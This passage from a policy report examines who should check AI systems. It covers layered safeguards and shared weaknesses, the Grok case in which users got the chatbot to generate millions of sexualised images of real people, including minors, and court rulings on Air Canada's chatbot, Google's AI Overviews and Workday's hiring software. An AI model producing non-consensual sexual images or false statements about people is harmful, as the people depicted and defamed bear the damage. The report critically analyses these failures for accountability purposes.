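| 32 percent | 32 percent | About 10 percent |
| 40 percent | 40 percent | 16 percent |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar numbers. Two layers can each miss about three times as many errors as one good layer and together still do about as well. With more layers, each can miss even more. Six independent checkers could each miss 68 percent of errors and together do as well as one checker who misses 10 percent. The Milstar checks still failed because none of them tested the software with the number that would be used in flight. Multiplying miss rates is meaningful only when every layer has some chance of catching the fault.

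The 40-and-10 row is the best defence of Anthropic's position. A lenient model with a strict filter still lets through fewer harmful requests than either safeguard would alone, and it refuses fewer harmless requests than two strict layers would. If two strict layers each wrongly block 5 percent of harmless requests, together they block almost 10 percent. If the developer relaxes the model until it wrongly blocks only 1 percent, the total falls to about 6 percent. For a minor harm, that reduction may well be worth letting through more harmful requests.

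The trade goes wrong when the builder in turn relies on the developer's safeguards. A small company reads that a model has been through extensive safety testing, concludes that its own filter would add little, and spends the money on something else. Neither company has been reckless by its own standards, but both planned on the 40-and-10 row and ended up with 40 and 40, or with no filter at all.

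### Shared weaknesses

If the model and the filter each miss 10 percent of harmful requests, together they miss 1 percent only if they fail independently, which is a strong assumption. If half of the harmful requests that get past the model also get past the filter, together they miss 5 percent. If the filter misses everything that the model misses, it adds cost without adding any protection.

AI products are likely to have some overlap of this kind. If a builder uses the same model to write an answer and to check it, wording that misleads the first copy has a fair chance of misleading the second. Long conversations weakened the safeguards in several of the toys that PIRG tested, and they could also weaken a checking model that reads the whole conversation. Nearly all the agents in the index rely on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Staufer and colleagues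 point out that this creates potential single points of failure, since a safety problem in one family could affect many products at once. They also see an advantage, because evaluators have only a few models to understand.

A builder can make its layers of protection more varied. HubSpot's Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models but adds a layer based on Purple Llama, a set of safety tools from Meta. That should help against faults specific to OpenAI's training, though companies that train on similar text may well produce models with similar blind spots. A limit outside the model, such as an access token without permission to delete storage, is likely to be more independent.

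### Sagan on redundancy

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, made the general case against relying on extra layers of protection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argued that more guards could reduce security, and identified three ways this might happen.

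The first is a common-mode error, a fault in which one part brings down others that were supposed to be independent. Each additional guard might secretly be working with the thieves, and could then disable the other guards. An extra safeguard in an AI product can also introduce a new hazard. A monitoring program that can read everything an agent does needs broad access to a company's data, and anyone who takes over the program gets that access too.

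Sagan's second problem is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect someone else to do the job. It is the same mechanism as in the 40-and-40 example and the steelworks signal that two departments each left for the other to repair. With software, the shirking happens when a company knows there is another filter behind its own and decides to spend less on building its filter, testing it and reading its alerts.

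The third is overcompensation. People who feel better protected take more risks, which may cancel out the added safety or even leave them less safe than before. For example, NASA kept flying the space shuttle after finding damage to the main rubber seals in its booster joints, partly because each joint had a second seal. In 1986 both seals in one joint failed, and *Challenger* was lost. Similarly, someone who would watch an unprotected AI agent closely may let it run overnight because the vendor advertises guardrails.

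Sagan's argument gives reason to expect an extra layer to help when it fails for different reasons from the existing ones, the people who run it are solely accountable for its results, and nobody treats it as permission to take more risk. By this standard, Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a good extra layer, because it works by a different mechanism from the model's training and Railway alone is responsible for it. Customers could still take more risk because of the delay, by keeping no backups elsewhere.

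A builder's filter for harmful text is a less certain case. It may miss the same harmful text that the model misses, and the builder can easily credit the filter with refusals that came from the model. If a tester sends a hundred harmful requests to the finished product and gets a hundred refusals, the filter may have caught none of them, because the model refused first. The builder can check by feeding harmful text straight into the filter and counting what gets through. The builder would then know how much protection would remain if the developer replaced the model with a more permissive one.

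## Grok's image editing and the user as the party held responsible

A single corporate group filled all the main roles when users of the social network X got the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI trained the model, built the chatbot and owned X, where people could publicly send Grok requests and Grok's account posted the results. Musk has since merged xAI with SpaceX, another of his companies, and xAI's official name is now SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps*.

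The safety constraint was that Grok must not make or publish sexualised images of real people without their consent, or of children at all.

### From launch to restriction

The Independent gives most of the main dates, and Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) covers the company's first official response.

- **29 December 2025:** X introduced a feature for altering photographs. Users had Grok remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual positions.
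- **3 January 2026:** X's safety account warned that it would punish users who made illegal content. It announced no change to Grok.
- **9 January:** X limited the feature to paying users.
- **14 January:** X added technical limits on edits that undress people.

The change of 9 January made users easier to trace through their payment details, which strengthened the threat of punishment, but a paying user could still get the same image. The limits of 14 January were the first to restrict the edits themselves. In a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), xAI said it had blocked all users from editing images of "real people in revealing clothing". It said it had blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing only in "jurisdictions where it's illegal".

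The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised. At that rate, Grok would have generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute.

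CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. This estimate is less precise because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could move it by a fifth in either direction.

The three million sexualised images that CCDH reported were not necessarily illegal or non-consensual. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs, the requests or whether anyone had consented, so the total may include adults who edited pictures of themselves and people who do not exist. The New York Times (2026) counted more conservatively and found that at least 41 percent of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. If a tenth of those images showed real women who had not consented, Grok posted an average of 20,000 of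 them a day.

### "The person holding it"

Someone on X compared Grok to a pen, saying that the person holding a pen, not the pen itself, decides what gets written. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reports Musk's reply that using Grok to create illegal content would have the same consequences as uploading it. X's safety account repeated the warning and said that X removes such content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the authorities where necessary.

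There is a fair case for holding users responsible. They picked the photographs and typed the requests. They also broke xAI's rules, which the company says prohibit nude deepfakes of people who have not consented, MPR News (2026) reported. The law already covered some of what they did. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, says that sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made by AI, was already illegal there, and that creating or requesting one became illegal on 6 February. A person refused by one image tool can also try another, but they can be convicted whichever tool they use.

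Software also can't reliably decide which edits to allow, because an image model cannot tell whether the woman in a photograph is the user, someone who has signed a release, or a stranger. A filter strict enough to protect strangers will also block edits that the woman pictured has agreed to.

The comparison with a pen fails because xAI had more control than a pen maker. A pen maker cannot see what its customers write or stop them. xAI could do both, because it received every request, its model generated every picture, and Grok's account on X published the results.

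The warning also covered only illegal content, which left out some of the harm. Many of the disputed images showed people in bikinis or underwear, which was illegal in some countries but not in others. Musk said on 14 January that he was not aware of any naked underage images from Grok, according to Lawfare. Even if there were none, complaints about children also concerned pictures of them in minimal clothing.

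### Deterring users and controlling the system

A user who asks Grok to undress a classmate in a photo has a means of control, since they can choose not to send the request. They also know what they are asking for and see the result. But they don't have the goal of enforcing the constraint, because they want the image it forbids. Relying on them is therefore different from relying on a pilot or an engineer, who may make a mistake but wants to avoid a crash.

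Punishment is meant to supply the missing goal by giving the user a reason to hold back. This will work on some people, and it should work better on X than in a private app, because many of the requests were public and came from identifiable accounts. It does little to deter users who expect to get away with it or who live where the picture is legal. Punishment also comes after the image exists, although a credible threat of it can prevent later ones.

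The volume made that threat hard to carry out. At 30 seconds per image, checking three million images would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Software could do most of the sorting, but if it were good enough to identify offenders, the company could run it before Grok posts the picture. If anything, blocking should need weaker evidence than punishment, because a wrongly refused edit harms a user much less than a permanent suspension or a call to the police.

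The person in the photograph has the strongest interest in how it is used but almost no control over it. She cannot stop a stranger from sending her picture to Grok, and she may learn about the result only when somebody shows it to her. In January, a group of 35 American attorneys general asked X to let all users decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. That would protect the pictures people post themselves, but it would not help someone without an account or someone whose photograph another person had uploaded.

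### What each safeguard could have stopped

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it could have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training and instructions | Before the image exists | Plainly sexual requests, on X or in the separate Grok app | Disguised requests; whether an adult had consented |
| The application's filters | Before anyone receives the image | Edits that show a photographed person in less clothing | Any route into the model that lacks the filter |
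| X's moderation | Usually after Grok has posted the image | Further spread on X | The making of the image; copies saved or shared elsewhere |
| Penalties for users | Days to months later | Repeat offences and some first ones | Users who are hard to trace; images that break no law |

Grok's published instructions forbade help with child abuse material and gave that rule the highest priority. But the rule applied to requests that "clearly intend to engage" in creating or distributing it. Another Ars Technica report, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, found that the instructions also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. Anthropic gives its model similar latitude on less serious harms, but until 14 January Grok's image editing had no filter strict enough to make up for a lenient model.

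Such a filter could work without determining whether the person pictured had consented. The application can detect when a user has supplied a photograph of a person, and it can block any edit that leaves that person in less clothing. This would also block some harmless edits, such as those by people who want to see themselves in a swimsuit. X adopted something close to this rule 16 days after launching the feature, so it was probably feasible before the launch.

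Moderation after posting performed worst on the most serious images. Particle.news reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of minors that CCDH found were still available when it checked. X could have held Grok's images for automatic checks before they appeared, which would have made moderation another filter.

The January limits seem to have helped. The attorneys general accepted that they appeared to have reduced the volume, though they asked for proof that the limits would last. But Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress real people after X had restricted the feature. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on the Grok platform. This is clear evidence of poor removal but weaker evidence that the new limits had failed, since old images can stay online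 after a filter stops new ones.

### One owner and the remaining gaps

Common ownership of the model and platform should remove some of the problems seen with chatbot toys. OpenAI may not have known that Kumma was a toy, but xAI knew what its product was for and could change the model, filters and platform without negotiating with anyone. It added limits within days of deciding to act.

X still left Grok out of its risk assessments, although both belonged to the same group. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and X had published three annual reports under it. None mentioned Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle studied how the two services fit together and concludes that Grok was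 either part of X or a related system, and that X should have included it. Perhaps the people assessing X thought Grok was another team's responsibility, as each department in Leplat's steelworks thought of the broken signal. X may also have left Grok out deliberately.

Vergnolle favours a harsher explanation for the weak safeguards, which is that xAI removed them or never built them because it wanted speed, edginess and market value. According to reports of internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. California's attorney general says xAI used a "spicy mode" for explicit content as a selling point. The 35 attorneys general called some of the chatbot's behaviour "a feature, not a bug", according to *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (Singer, Chun and colleagues,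 2026). These are the views of critics and prosecutors, and much of the litigation that could test them is still pending, but they fit the sequence of events. On 3 January xAI had the means and the feedback, but it chose to warn users, which suggests that the condition it lacked was a strong enough goal.

Because the same corporate group developed and deployed Grok, X had no outside model supplier that could cut it off. OpenAI, by contrast, could suspend the maker of the toy bear Kumma when the bear's conversations became public. Pressure on X had to come from outside the group, mainly from regulators, courts and the press.

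### Where regulators placed the duty

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. British law requires platforms to take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering illegal content, and to manage the risk that people will use the service to commit certain serious offences. The duty therefore falls on X whatever its users intend. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, Ofcom called the January limits a "welcome development" but continued its investigation. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom also planned to test Grok on X in February and March, using accounts it controlled. With its own tests, Ofcom would not have to rely only on what X reported.

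Ofcom found that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with one another through the service. The same image from the same model could therefore fall under Ofcom's rules on X but outside most of them in the separate app. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a wider investigation into X and xAI, covering both the development and the use of Grok.

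By October, Ofcom had made no findings about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a separate weakness in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

On 26 January, the EU began examining whether X had assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether it should have submitted a special risk report before deploying Grok's functions, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The case was still open in early December.

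California demanded that xAI, the model's maker, stop creating the images, stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation by others, and confirm its steps within five days (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The state does not appear to have announced an outcome.

Minnesota went furthest, with penalties for companies of up to $500,000 each time someone uses their product to make such an image. xAI sued, calling the law an overbroad ban on free speech. It said that strict liability, with no exemption for companies that take precautions, left it "no practical choice but to restrict" Grok's image editing. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) supports part of the complaint, because the law could cover people who edit photographs of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota backed an earlier version of the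 law but opposed the final one. But xAI also concedes in its argument that it could restrict the feature if leaving it open cost enough.

Courts have disagreed about whether Minnesota may enforce the law while the lawsuit continues. A federal judge declined to block it on 4 September, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that a federal appeals court sided with xAI and put the law on hold. The CBS report is undated, so it is unclear which ruling came later.

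People in the pictures have gone to court. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If she wins, she would gain some control over the system, whereas damages would only compensate her. In California, a federal judge refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). According to a court filing by the Minnesota Attorney General, SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

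An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the ban or should have enforced its existing rules instead. X already had duties to assess risk in Britain and the EU before Grok's editing feature launched, and a serious assessment could have caught the problem before anyone used the feature. But no such duty that Ofcom could enforce applied to the standalone Grok app.

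## Court rulings on who must check an AI system's output

X blamed Grok's images on the users who had wanted them. In each of three other disputes, the company argued that checking the output or making the final decision was the job of people who wanted a correct result: an airline passenger, people using a search engine, and employers choosing whom to interview.

### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced fares to bereaved travellers, and that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week, but the airline refused. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page stating that customers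 could not claim the reduction after travelling.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which can arise when a seller does not take reasonable care to give customers accurate information. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and that the right answer was elsewhere on its website. Rivers found that the airline was responsible for the whole site and had not explained why customers should have to "double-check" one part against another, or how Moffatt could have known which part to trust.

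Rivers also wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". The phrase is Rivers's summary of a position that the airline barely explained, though Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, and many others quote it as the airline's own argument.

Moffatt also phoned the airline on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be, and a human representative said that each flight would cost about C$380. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned when customers had to apply. A customer who does not suspect an error may ask a human a question that does not reveal it, and come away reassured.

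The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It made two C$10 addition errors, both at Moffatt's expense, so the damages should have been C$670.88. Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed.

Lawyers often cite the case, but it has little legal force. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada sent an employee to argue the case, did not produce the contract terms it relied on, and did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using. The conversation predated ChatGPT's release, and the bot may have followed a script that the airline could have proofread. The tribunal did not have to decide what reasonable care would mean for a chatbot built on a language model.

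### Google's search summaries

In January 2026, a user searched Google for the name of a German publisher's online shop and *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a term Google had suggested. Above the ordinary results, Google displayed an AI Overview that reported signs of fraud and dubious practices, described how the supposed scam worked and advised readers what to do about it. It also connected the publisher and a subsidiary to unrelated companies. The first source cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

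The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text. Two weeks later Google asked for more information.

The publishers then went to the Regional Court Munich I. On 28 May, the court barred Google from repeating eight of the ten statements the parent company had complained about, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). It rejected the complaints about the other two because one was not in the overview and the publishers had not shown the other to be false.

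German courts previously let search engines wait to act until someone reported an obvious violation, because no search engine can investigate every page it lists. Google wanted the same treatment. It argued that readers could use the links to see where the information came from and to check the summary, and that people know not to trust AI blindly.

The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and included claims that none of the linked pages made. It accepted that readers might be able to check the overview, but held that this did not excuse Google for publishing it. German courts already apply that rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read no further. The overview also made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would lose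 much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if readers had to open every link.

The judges also considered who was able to check the summary. Google could compare it with the source pages without contacting the people who wrote them, but had not done so even after the publishers complained. The court left open whether Google has to check before anyone complains, so the judgment does not clearly require Google to test its summaries before showing them, although some reports could give that impression.

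By the time of the hearing, Google's overviews had changed, and one now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google argued that this removed the danger. The court disagreed because, even by Google's own account, nobody could be sure that the old text would not come back. Google's control is limited because it is harder to permanently correct text that a model writes afresh than a sentence on a fixed web page.

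*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) considers the theory of liability unusual, though it finds the falsehood itself ordinary. The ruling against Google is only an interim injunction from a court of first instance. It awards no damages, and the law it applies does not require the publishers to prove that Google was at fault. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) discusses the ruling alongside a Berlin judgment from a few days later, as part of an emerging debate.

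Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). No appeal decision appears to have been published by early December. In Germany, appeals over interim injunctions end at the higher regional court, so the highest civil court could rule on the question only in a full lawsuit. Google says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors". The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that the company did not explain how it distinguishes these errors from AI Overviews as a whole.

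### Workday and the employers that use its software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for race, age and disability discrimination.

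Workday argued that anti-discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it is neither because it only sells software. Mobley's complaint quotes Workday's website, which promised to cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday was not an employment agency, but could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed it their traditional task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward.

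At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer to consider a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using it do not know this. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would then be liable unless the vendor was, and Lin wrote that agency liability exists to close this gap. Employers still cannot escape liability by delegating the work, so under her reading the vendor and the employer can both be responsible for the same decision. Her reading does not settle which of them should test the tool.

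In May 2025 Lin let Mobley's age claim proceed as a collective action, so other rejected applicants over 40 could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as a low bar, and Workday can later ask the court to split the claims up again. The group could be very large. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that, according to Workday, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the relevant period.

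Workday opposed the collective action partly by arguing that it makes no employment recommendations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). On 22 June 2026, Lin largely refused to dismiss newer claims under California law and the federal disability law. Workday responded that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported.

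No court has found that Workday's software discriminates or that it makes the decisions. Lin's rulings so far mostly decide whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. The answer may also differ between employers, some of whom could switch the AI features on or off, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025).

Workday is probably best placed to discover a bias, whoever makes the screening decisions. A rejected applicant sees only a rejection email, and an employer sees only the results for its own applicants. Suppose the software passes 30 percent of younger applicants and 20 percent of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 50 applicants in each group would see 15 younger and 10 older applicants pass, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If 1,000 such employers pooled their results, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.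 Workday might be able to pool them, depending on its contracts.

Workday says that it tests its products rigorously and that they use only job qualifications, not traits such as age or disability. But a qualification can be a proxy for such a trait. A gap in employment may reflect an illness, and one of the claims Lin allowed to continue is that the software penalises such gaps. To test for this, Workday would need to know which applicants had been ill, information it says its tools do not use.

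### How often people catch a wrong answer

Google's argument that readers can check its summaries was partly sound. Anyone who opened the law firm's article would have seen that it did not mention the publishers. But few people open the links. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a link in Google's AI summary in only 1 percent of visits to results pages that had one.

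A person who does not click the source links may still doubt the summary, and for most searches a mistake does no harm. But the links would not always help a person check the summary. According to *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet*, an analysis published by The New York Times found that about 9 percent of Google's overviews were inaccurate and about 56 percent had inaccurate source links.

Workday's customers are professionals with more reason to check, but professionals also defer to software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

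| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81 percent | 25 percent |
| Very experienced | 82 percent | 46 percent |

The radiologists could see every image, so they had the information they needed to disagree with the software. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The software in the experiment was wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate, though people might watch a more accurate system less closely.

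A hiring experiment comes closer to the Workday dispute. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between candidates for 16 occupations, using résumés that were controlled for quality and indicated race. People who had no AI advice, or advice without a racial preference, chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, people chose candidates from that group up to 90 percent of the time. The advice influenced even some people who thought it was poor.

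Nobody got or lost a job in this experiment, and a recruiter who has to defend a choice to a manager might take more care, but higher stakes do not seem to solve the problem. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them how they were doing improved their results, but a wrong chatbot still made them less accurate.

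Human checks can still help, since radiologists in these experiments corrected some of the errors, and one recruiter may notice a mistake that another misses. But a company that relies on a person to catch nearly every error needs evidence that the person does so.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen when such a check fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can likewise absorb the blame for an accident, despite having had limited control over the technology, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

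One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators then made serious mistakes, and much of the blame fell on them. Of the four conditions, they had the goal and some of the means, but their feedback was false.

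Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents, so it shows how blame can shift to an operator but not how often this happens. Not everyone close to an accident is in a crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The F-15 pilots in Iraq had poor information, but they also chose to fire without making a call that the rules required.

The idea fits a recruiter who uses screening software better than it fits an airline passenger. A recruiter who approves a list of recommended candidates has formally made the decision and can be disciplined for it. But she may never have seen the applicants the software ranked low, and she cannot tell from a handful of vacancies whether it treats older people worse. Moffatt, the airline passenger, and the German publishers had even less control. Moffatt would have paid for the airline's mistake, and the publishers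 would have been harmed when readers failed to check Google's.

### What a ruling can change

Google could have compared its summary with its sources, and it had received a complaint that showed where to look. It seems to have lacked a strong enough reason to do the comparison, and a fine of up to €250,000 per breach provides one. The Munich case supports Schneier's more general argument that liability is one of the main ways for the public to demand accuracy, and that without it companies would have an incentive to replace liable humans with software that nobody is responsible for.

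The rulings may still give companies too weak or too narrow a reason to check their systems' output. An award of C$812 would hardly pay for a day of testing an airline's chatbot, although the bad publicity surely cost Air Canada more. Google could comply with the injunction by blocking overviews for searches about two publishers, without changing the rest of the system. A broader duty would be much harder to meet. Schneier calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, assuming that every search produces a summary. In Pew's data only 18 percent did, which would reduce the figure to about 3,000. The share has probably grown since, but at either rate only software could do the checking, and a court order cannot make that software reliable.

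Lawsuits also provide feedback, though slowly and only from people who learn what happened to them. Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision. Mobley's case is in its fourth year, and the court has not yet considered whether the software discriminates. The case may eventually force Workday to hand over data that no applicant could have collected. But the prospect of a lawsuit could discourage a vendor from measuring bias, since the results might become evidence against it.

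A similar problem arises when liability depends on who made the decision. Workday's defence would be stronger if recruiters at each employer had to approve every rejection, and a vendor could add such a step cheaply. But if the recruiters accepted nearly all of the software's suggestions, as people did in the hiring experiment, applicants would be little safer and the blame would shift to the recruiters.

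## How the EU AI Act divides duties along the supply chain

Courts decide who should have checked an AI system only after somebody complains of a harm, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns many of these checks in advance. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Amendments in July 2026 postponed most of those rules to December 2027 or August 2028, so there is no evidence yet of how well this division of duties works.

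The 2021 proposal for the Act was simpler than the final version. Engler and Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, objected that it assumed a linear chain in which one company puts a system on the market and is responsible for it. They described seven different arrangements. The final Act sets separate duties for companies that supply models, and it includes rules for transferring duties from one company to another.

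### Roles and duties

The Act separates general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, from the systems that companies build with them, such as hiring tools. The model developer is the provider of the model, the application builder is the provider of the system, and whoever operates the system is usually its deployer. A company that has someone else develop a system is also a provider if it puts the system on the market under its own name, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*.

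| Party | Role in the Act | Duties that matter most to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Give builders documentation about the model (Article 53) |
| Application builder | Provider of a system; stricter duties if it is high-risk | Manage risks, design for human oversight, write instructions, correct faults (Articles 14 and 16); monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) |
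| Operator | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it, suspend it if it presents a risk (Article 26) |
| End user | None for purely personal use | None |

Article 53, in the European Commission's online text, lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, ask for a model's evaluation results. Builders of AI systems that use the model must receive documents that give them a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to trade secret protections. The minimum contents of these documents, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, include the model's intended tasks, its input formats and the origin of its training data, but not the results of bias tests. A builder that wants those results must argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without them, or negotiate for them.

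Developers of the most powerful models can also follow a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the code, each developer decides who within the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks its largest risks.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems share responsibility for human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms were competent and free to disagree, so a deployer could satisfy Article 26 and still catch few errors.

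Deployers must monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions, and the provider's own monitoring relies partly on what deployers report. If the instructions omit a check, the deployer has less reason to do it, and the provider may then take the lack of complaints as a sign that the system is working well.

### How a company becomes a provider

A deployer, distributor or other company can take on a provider's duties without having built the system. The European Commission's text of Article 25 lists three ways this can happen:

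- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider by supplying information, technical access and other help. Under the July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), this includes, where relevant, documentation detailed enough to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

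A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. Together, these changes would probably make the retailer a provider. It is less clear whether the retailer would become one if it only adjusted the scoring weights and lowered the shortlist cut-off in the settings the vendor supplied, though this could also change who gets rejected.

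General-purpose assistants raise a similar problem. An employer might give all its staff a chatbot, which HR staff then start using to compare job candidates. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the employer has changed the chatbot's purpose. If so, many ordinary employers could become providers of high-risk systems without noticing. Otherwise, the chatbot may influence who gets a job without anyone having a duty to test it for that use.

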